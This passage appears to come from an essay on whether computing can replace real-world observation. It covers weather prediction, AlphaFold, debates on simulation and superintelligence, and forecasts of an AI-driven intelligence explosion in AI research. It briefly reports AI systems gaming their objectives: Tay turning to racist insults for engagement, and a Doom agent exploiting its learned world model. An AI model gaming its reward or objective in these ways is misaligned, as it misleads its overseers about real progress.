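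Small errors in that starting state grow. If an error doubles every day, an error of 0.01 degrees becomes 0.08 after three days and more than 10 after ten. Halving the initial error adds one day of useful forecast, and cutting it tenfold adds 3.3 days. A faster computer can use smaller boxes, with each halving of their width taking about eight times as much computation, but it can't measure the wind over the Pacific. The usual estimate is that individual weather systems become unpredictable after about two weeks. This limit goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days, though it is associated with Edward Lorenz.

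Forecasters estimate the starting state by *data assimilation*, which blends new measurements with the previous forecast. Suppose the last forecast gives 15 degrees for a town, with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 17, with a typical error of 1. The best estimate x minimises

(x − 15)²/4 + (x − 17)²/1,

which gives 16.6 degrees, with a typical error of about 0.9. The blend is better than either source alone.

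A widely used method, called 4DVAR, does this for the whole atmosphere and for several hours at once. It looks for the starting state x_0 that minimises

(x_0 − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x_0 − x_b) + Σ_t (y_t − H(x_t))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y_t − H(x_t)).

Here x_b is the previous forecast and y_t the measurements at time t. The model computes x_t by running forward from x_0, and H converts that state into what the instruments should have read. The matrix B describes the typical errors of the forecast, and R those of the instruments. A noon reading helps to correct the estimate for six in the morning, because only some morning states lead to it. The model also carries information from one place to another, so a ship's report from yesterday improves today's estimate downwind. Computing makes the measurements usable, but forecasters still need new ones every day.

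### Forecasts from a learned model

Since 2022, neural networks have taken over much of the forward calculation. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), by Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GraphCast, which predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses each prediction as input for the next. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, whereas a conventional model needs a supercomputer. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures.

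Part of that lead comes from the scoring. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to blur its forecast when a storm's position is uncertain, because squared error penalises a sharp storm in the wrong place twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it occurred. GenCast, a successor, meets much of this objection by producing a range of sharp forecasts. Its developers reported in 2024 that it beat ECMWF's own set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

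GraphCast's speed depends on earlier computing as well as observation. It was trained on about four decades of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which blends historical measurements with a physics model. It also starts each forecast from the same kind of blend as the conventional forecast, so it inherits that blend's errors.

### A starting state chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, examined how much those errors contribute to a bad forecast. With a neural network, unlike most physics models, it is easy to calculate how each input affects the final error. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state, compared the forecast with what ERA5 recorded afterwards, and used this calculation to adjust the starting state and reduce the difference. They repeated this many times, keeping GraphCast's weights fixed,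 and lengthened the forecast in steps from an initial two days.

Across 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, the average squared error at day ten fell by 86%, and even the worst case improved by 77%. Optimising over 32 days, which was done for 61 of the dates, produced forecasts that were about as good at day 15 as ordinary ones at day 5 and kept practical skill, by the usual definition, until day 27.5. The adjustments were no larger than the typical uncertainty in a starting state, so GraphCast could stay close to the real weather for weeks from a state that forecasters could not have ruled out.

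This method doesn't extend real forecasts, because it finds the starting state using the weather of the following weeks, which forecasters don't have yet. It is 4DVAR with measurements from the period being forecast. Forecasters also can't learn one standard correction from the results, because adding the average adjustment to every starting state cut the error by only 1% to 2%.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted states were nearer the truth, because an adjustment can reduce forecast error by compensating for a fault in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by starting a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, from the same states. Its error fell by 21% at day four, when the benefit peaked, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference has other causes. For example, Pangu-Weather takes the state at one starting time and GraphCast takes two, so Pangu-Weather received only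 half of the adjustment.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the state and 80% for adjusting both. Adjusting just one of the network's matrices, through 1,536 adjustable numbers, removed 71% of the error at day ten. These results add to the doubt, because large improvements are easy to get when the correct answer is available to fit to, and they don't identify what caused the error.

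They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, keeping a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts and otherwise changing GraphCast's weights. The corrected states now improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 79% and 14% without the check. A change that helps both models is more likely to correct a real error in the starting state, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share its biases. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result is evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

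Weather services have a clearer record than robotaxi companies because every forecast can be checked within days, and anyone with the archive can rerun past forecasts. Researchers can repeat a season of forecasts without one satellite's data to measure how much that data helped. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the long-run improvement at about one extra day of forecast range per decade. Better measurements, models and computers all contributed, but the trend alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

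### Protein structure, where observation replaced computing

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Christian Anfinsen had shown by the 1960s that some proteins refold by themselves after a chemist unravels them, so for these the sequence determines the shape. In principle, a computer with unlimited power could derive the shape from the sequence and the laws of physics.

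A simulation of a protein's moving atoms advances by about 2 millionths of a billionth of a second per step. A protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold therefore needs about 500 billion steps, each of which calculates the forces among thousands of atoms. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011) simulated the folding of 12 proteins on a computer built for the purpose, but none had more than 80 amino acids. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and fold more slowly.

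Experimenters had spent decades determining protein structures with X-rays and other methods, and had put well over 100,000 of them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold, which Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), learned from these structures. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species, which are variants that have survived natural selection. If a change at one position in the chain tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded shape, because a mutation that spoils the fit can survive if a second one repairs it.

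CASP, a blind contest held every two years, tests structure predictions on protein sequences whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best group's was 2.8. Researchers had treated protein folding as a problem that needed more computing, but AlphaFold solved much of it using stored observations.

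AlphaFold also learned from its own output. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network on the archive, had it predict structures for about 350,000 observed sequences with no known structure, and discarded the low-confidence parts. They then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter real structures, after making the predicted examples harder, such as by hiding some of the related sequences. Accuracy improved considerably. A single round with real structures in the mixture did not risk model collapse, but the network's own confidence scores were the only filter on the predictions.

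Researchers still dispute whether AlphaFold has learned physics. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) withheld the related sequences and gave the network candidate shapes. It was very good at ranking accurate shapes above inaccurate ones. The researchers concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, a measure of how stable a shape is, and needs the related sequences mainly to find a starting point for its search.

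Later tests of AlphaFold are less favourable. Some proteins switch between two folds, and a model that had learned the physics should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated hundreds of thousands of predictions. The predictions included both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven that were not.

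*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, which predict how a protein binds a small molecule. The researchers changed the amino acids that hold the molecule in place, in one test replacing them all with bulky ones that fill the binding pocket. A real molecule would no longer fit, but the programs mostly still placed it there. They seem to have learned where such molecules usually sit in proteins of that family better than the physics that determines the position.

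Experimental checks matter most for proteins unlike those in the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, and experimenters have checked only a small fraction. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared some predictions with raw X-ray data and found that even parts with very high confidence scores sometimes disagreed with the measurements. They advise treating the predictions as hypotheses.

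Some researchers are now adding simulation back into protein prediction. BioEmu, a Microsoft model from 2025, learned from predicted structures, laboratory measurements of stability, and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated atomic motion. It predicts the range of shapes a protein moves between. The archive has little evidence of this range because it consists mostly of still pictures.

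## Arguments about how far simulation can carry AI

AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best chess program after four hours of playing against itself. Some people expect AI to overtake humans at most other activities through similar practice in simulated worlds. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues against this in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI, about winter 2023–24).

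### Lee's case that the data come first

Lee distinguishes board games from everything else. A program that wins at chess on a computer has won a real game, but a program that drives a simulated car well has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving on a real road. Engineers need records of real driving to make the simulator more realistic, so Lee concludes that simulation depends on real-world data and can't replace it.

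The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), calling games "a very, very unusual thing." They are unusual partly because they define winning. As a contrasting example, Domingos cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to engage people and turned to racist insults because they got the most response. The article also discussed whether a machine could learn protein folding as a game, by trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold instead learned mostly from structures that experimenters had measured, which supports Domingos's point.

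Lee is right that simulators need data, but some need very little. The racing drone that beat human champions needed about 50 seconds of recorded flight to correct its simulator, and the four-legged robot needed under four minutes. Engineers already knew the mechanics, so they only had to measure a few things. The robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, which Lee cites as a success for simulation, completed the full sequence in two of ten trials after 13,000 simulated years of training.

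Lee thinks other people are the main obstacle for self-driving cars. To simulate a police officer directing traffic, he writes, a computer would have to simulate the officer's brain. This requirement is too strong, because a simulator only has to predict what people do. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of recordings to get human-like driving from self-play, though such a short sample probably doesn't include a police officer waving cars through a red light.

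His account of Waymo is out of date. He wrote that its cars did not yet carry passengers on freeways and that 20 billion simulated miles had not made them superhuman. The cars now carry passengers on freeways and, by Waymo's count, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This doesn't refute him, because the company has also driven about 250 million more real miles.

Lee's other argument is about failures that nobody has thought of. A rocket can fail because a part can't withstand the cold, fuel sloshes in its tank and pushes the rocket off course, or someone left a step off the launch checklist. Engineers who know about a danger can include it in the simulator, but they can also just prevent it in the rocket. If they don't know about it, they will probably do neither.

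This is too strong for failures that follow from physics already in the simulator. A program that solves the equations for moving liquids will make the fuel slosh even if its authors never considered the possibility, just as the rules of Go allowed the ring attack on KataGo before anyone found it, though a program that treats the fuel as a fixed weight will not. But no law of physics implies the faulty part or the missing checklist step, which are facts about one supplier and one launch crew.

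### King's reply that physics is a rule book too

Lee was partly answering Isaac King, who had criticised an earlier article of his in the comments on Understanding AI. King argues that the real world also follows rules, the laws of physics, so a program can in principle work out where each action leads. The world offers vastly more possible moves than chess, but chess already has too many for any computer to go through. AlphaZero dealt with this by learning which lines were worth examining, and King sees no sharp boundary between chess and other problems that would stop the same approach from working elsewhere.

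A 500-tonne rocket contains about 3 × 10^31 atoms. Simulating a ten-minute flight atom by atom, with the tiny time steps used in protein simulations, would take about 10^49 atom updates. A machine doing 10^18 updates a second would need roughly 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Computing perfect play in chess would take even longer, but AlphaZero succeeded at chess without it.

AlphaZero's network only approximates the value of a position, but the program can check its estimates against the correct results of finished games, which it gets by computing alone. Engineers also take shortcuts when they simulate a rocket, treating air and fuel as continuous substances and ignoring most other detail. To find out whether the ignored detail matters, they have to compare the simulation with a real rocket.

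One commenter on Lee's earlier article made this objection. Another answered that nobody builds trial skyscrapers and watches them fall down. Engineers, he said, get a new design right the first time by using simulation and what they know from earlier buildings. He asked why, if more data can reduce the number of tests to one, it couldn't reduce the number to zero.

Simulation can replace new tests of a design when earlier observations already cover everything that matters in it. Laboratories have tested steel and concrete thoroughly, and a new skyscraper loads them in familiar ways, but a new rocket may put materials under conditions that nobody has measured. Skyscrapers therefore show that old observations can replace new ones, which is a weaker claim than that computing can replace observation.

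A simulation also needs data on the current state of the world, which the laws alone don't provide. Lee imagines China using AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The planners would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether its allies have secret weapons, and how the American public would react. Similarly, weather forecasters know the equations well but still have to measure the atmosphere every day.

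King replies that hidden information changes little, because a planner can assign probabilities to what the opponent might do and choose the move with the best expected result. This method is too simple for poker, where the opponent's behaviour depends on how the planner would have played other hands. Programs have solved that problem with more computing, which was possible because the rules fix the odds of every deal. In war, no rule gives the odds that a government has a secret weapon. War also involves allies, and the Diplomacy experiments showed that agents trained only on copies of themselves do badly among players with other conventions.

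In a comment on Lee's later Understanding AI article, someone who appears to be King agreed that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would need outside data for its simulations. He thought he and Lee disagreed mainly about how much better than human engineers it would be at making simulations.

### How much a few observations can reveal

Some people argue that AI programs need so much data because they lack the computing to learn more from each piece of it. On this view, the world already offers plenty of experience. If 30 million Go players paired off for a two-hour game, they would produce 15 million games in an afternoon, not far short of the 21 million that AlphaZero played against itself.

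Several experiments support the idea that more computing can replace some observation. MuZero Reanalyze learned Atari games from a hundredth of MuZero's experience by searching old positions again, though it played less well. DreamerV3 needed less play when its networks were larger. But when Kang and colleagues doubled a robot policy's training inside a faulty video model, the policy did not improve. Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound on the data needed, which applies to any method, however much computing it uses.

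Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a bold case for getting more out of little data. In a world where the average person is about as clever as our brightest students, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, having sent a grid of about 4.2 million bits. After ten years of study, scientists theorize that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and later messages support the theory. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

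Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, because a new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a question gives no information about it. He measures human performance against *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that considers every possible program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. A program 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable and needs 20 bits of evidence in its favour to catch up. No real computer can run this method, but it shows how much could be learned from the data with unlimited computing.

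A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that the frames of the falling apple are nearly all alike. The first few show that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but by the twentieth frame there is almost nothing left to learn. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records many pixels but very little information. The same objection applies to King's suggestion that a network fed with physics data, such as the petabyte a day from the Large Hadron Collider, would learn to predict human behaviour as a side effect. Proton collisions may reveal physical laws that govern people, but they carry no information about what a particular person remembers or wants.

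The apple video also lacks the evidence needed to single out the right theory of gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, while a light breeze pushes on them with billions of times more force. Henry Cavendish measured gravitational attraction between objects with a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance, enclosed to keep out draughts. General relativity's prediction of how far an apple falls differs from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, far too little to show on a webcam. Titotal argues that the viewer would have no reason to prefer general relativity to simpler theories.

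Titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky makes. *That Alien Message* says only that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, but titotal takes it to mean that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely. The weaker claim is plausible. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the fact that someone in a closed box can't easily tell acceleration from gravity, so a clever enough viewer might follow the same path to general relativity. The webcam footage would still give it no reason to believe the theory.

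Similarly, in Yudkowsky's story, two theories of the grid survive ten years of analysis: the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton, which is a kind of computer program. When the stars flicker again, the first 128 bits rule out the automaton. A planet of geniuses could not settle the question by analysis alone, but their ten years of work are why two minutes of observation were enough.

AlphaFold gives Yudkowsky some support, because the related protein sequences it used contained information about shape that chemists had not exploited as well. But it learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, so it does not support the idea that a few observations are enough. Titotal agrees that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but argues that it would still have needed the experiments. To show how easily a viewer could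 go wrong, he illustrated his article with pictures of an apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

### Learning algorithms that transfer

More recently, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will not hold AI back for long. It describes a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre and each advance speeds up the next. During this period, the systems would find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then use it to train AI for real jobs with a modest amount of real data.

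An algorithm developed on digital tasks might fail outside them, but Forethought argues that a training method can transfer to new tasks even when a network trained with it can't. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train networks for both. The Transformer, a network design invented for text, also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved on the savanna and now copes with theoretical physics. AI companies would be better placed than evolution to find methods that transfer, because they could develop a method on some tasks, test it on very different ones, and repeat.

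The best evidence in this report for that step is DayDreamer, in which a learning method developed in simulation taught a real four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. AlphaZero is weaker evidence because its method transferred between games that all had exact rules and two opposed players, and it needed tens of millions of games for each. Similar self-play produced Hanabi and Diplomacy agents that did badly with unfamiliar partners, so a method, like a trained network, can fail when the kind of problem changes. A method tuned on code and mathematics, where feedback is quick and exact, may also do worse on jobs where feedback is slow.

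Forethought then estimates how long it would take to gather the real data. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about 600,000 hours, more than 200 times the amount of gameplay Dreamer 4 used to learn Minecraft.

The estimate's arithmetic is correct, but the number of years overstates what the recordings would cover. A problem that a worker meets once in ten years would appear about 30 times, but one that occurs once in 1,000 working years would have only a 26% chance of appearing. Everyone would record the same four months, so the data would miss events at other times of year and results that take longer to arrive. The recordings are also offline data, so they can't show the results of choices that no worker made. An AI could match the workers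 from such data, but it might need to try things itself to surpass them.

Forethought concedes a good deal:

- **Reaching the starting point.** A shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, since much of that work is varied and leaves few records.
- **The "paradigm tax".** Today's models understand current techniques because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When an AI invents a technique, there is no such material, so the AI will be worse at using it.
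- **The human-quality ceiling.** Companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate skills. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples itself, which is harder.
- **Access.** Firms may refuse to hand over the data that give them an advantage.

It still predicts that progress will accelerate, because the paradigm tax and the quality ceiling slow every stage by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and progress still accelerates.

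This depends on the delay being proportional. If each advance also needed two months of new observation that nobody could speed up, the advances would take 14, 8, 5 and 3.5 months, and none would ever take less than two. Medicine and rocketry have delays of this kind. Forethought's argument therefore works best if the explosion can happen in a field where experiments need little besides computers.

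### AI research as a special case

AI research comes close to being a field in which computing can replace observation. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works can train a network with it and test the result. The computation is itself the real experiment, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. Given the program and the training data, an unlimited computer could work out how any network would turn out. Much of AI research is therefore limited by computation in the same sense as chess.

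Computing can't replace all observation in AI research. Researchers can't calculate what users will find helpful, and new training data may have to come from people or laboratories. Experiments also usually run on small networks to save money, and a method that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. This scale gap is the field's version of the reality gap, except that enough computing would close it.

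The dispute is therefore about whether AI systems can speed up research without a matching increase in computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such progress would keep accelerating by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

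The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They put the third quantity at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

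Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the reported gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by only about 50%, but effort has to double to keep up the pace. They conclude that progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

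The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, below their 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give about 4% per point. The calculation can support either conclusion, depending on which published figures are used.

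Computing could be the bottleneck in more than one way. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. A better researcher might need fewer experiments by choosing better ones, but economists disagree about how much this can make up for limited computing. An attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure it was inconclusive.

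The other problem is that some improvements help only large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used for training. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 5 to 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 50 to 100 and then stays there. Forethought considers it plausible that algorithms would improve half as fast if training computing stopped growing, and says this could prevent the explosion. Halving the return to research in Cunningham's condition raises the threshold from 15% to about 31%.

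A possible reply is that researchers found methods that suit large models because they kept getting more computing, and would have found other methods if their computing had stayed fixed. Nobody has tested this. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

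Even if progress accelerates, it may do so only in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress where checking requires waiting for real-world results. An AI could then become far better at AI research without becoming much better at running a hospital.

### Simulators and the demand for computing

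A faster computer is little help to someone betting on a coin that has not been tossed, because the arithmetic takes seconds. A person or program deciding with the help of a good simulator benefits from more computing, because each extra hour provides new rollouts to learn from. This continues until the simulator's errors matter more than the shortage of rollouts.

Suppose an agent judges an action by averaging the results of N rollouts in a simulator. If the results have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulator is wrong by e on average, the typical error of the agent's estimate is √(e² + 1/N). The table shows this error for two simulators, one twice as accurate as the other.

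| Rollouts | Error with e = 0.05 | Error with e = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.103 |
| 400 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 1,600 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.025 |

With the worse simulator, the two sources of error are equal at 400 rollouts. At 10,000 rollouts, unlimited further computing would reduce the total error by 0.001, while measurements that halved the simulator's error would reduce it by 0.024. From then on, observation is worth much more than computing, unless it is also much more expensive.

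Better measurements also make more computing useful again. With the better simulator, model error starts to dominate only after 1,600 rollouts, four times as many as before. The drone's developers did something like this when they corrected their simulator and resumed training in it. An agent with an approximate simulator may therefore alternate between needing more computing and needing more data.

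Under exact rules e is zero, and demand for computing stops only when the answer is perfect or further improvement is no longer worth its price. AlphaProof, for example, was still solving more problems after a 360,000-fold increase in computing per problem. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, predicted in the 2018 Quanta Magazine article that self-play and other methods that use very large amounts of computing would become increasingly important. Demand is also growing in AI research. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The chart does not measure how much research the money produced.

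An agent with an approximate simulator may not detect when more computing has stopped helping, because its simulated results can keep improving. The Doom agent that stopped the monsters from shooting was a success when judged only by its learned model, and a similar agent would have reason to continue the same training.
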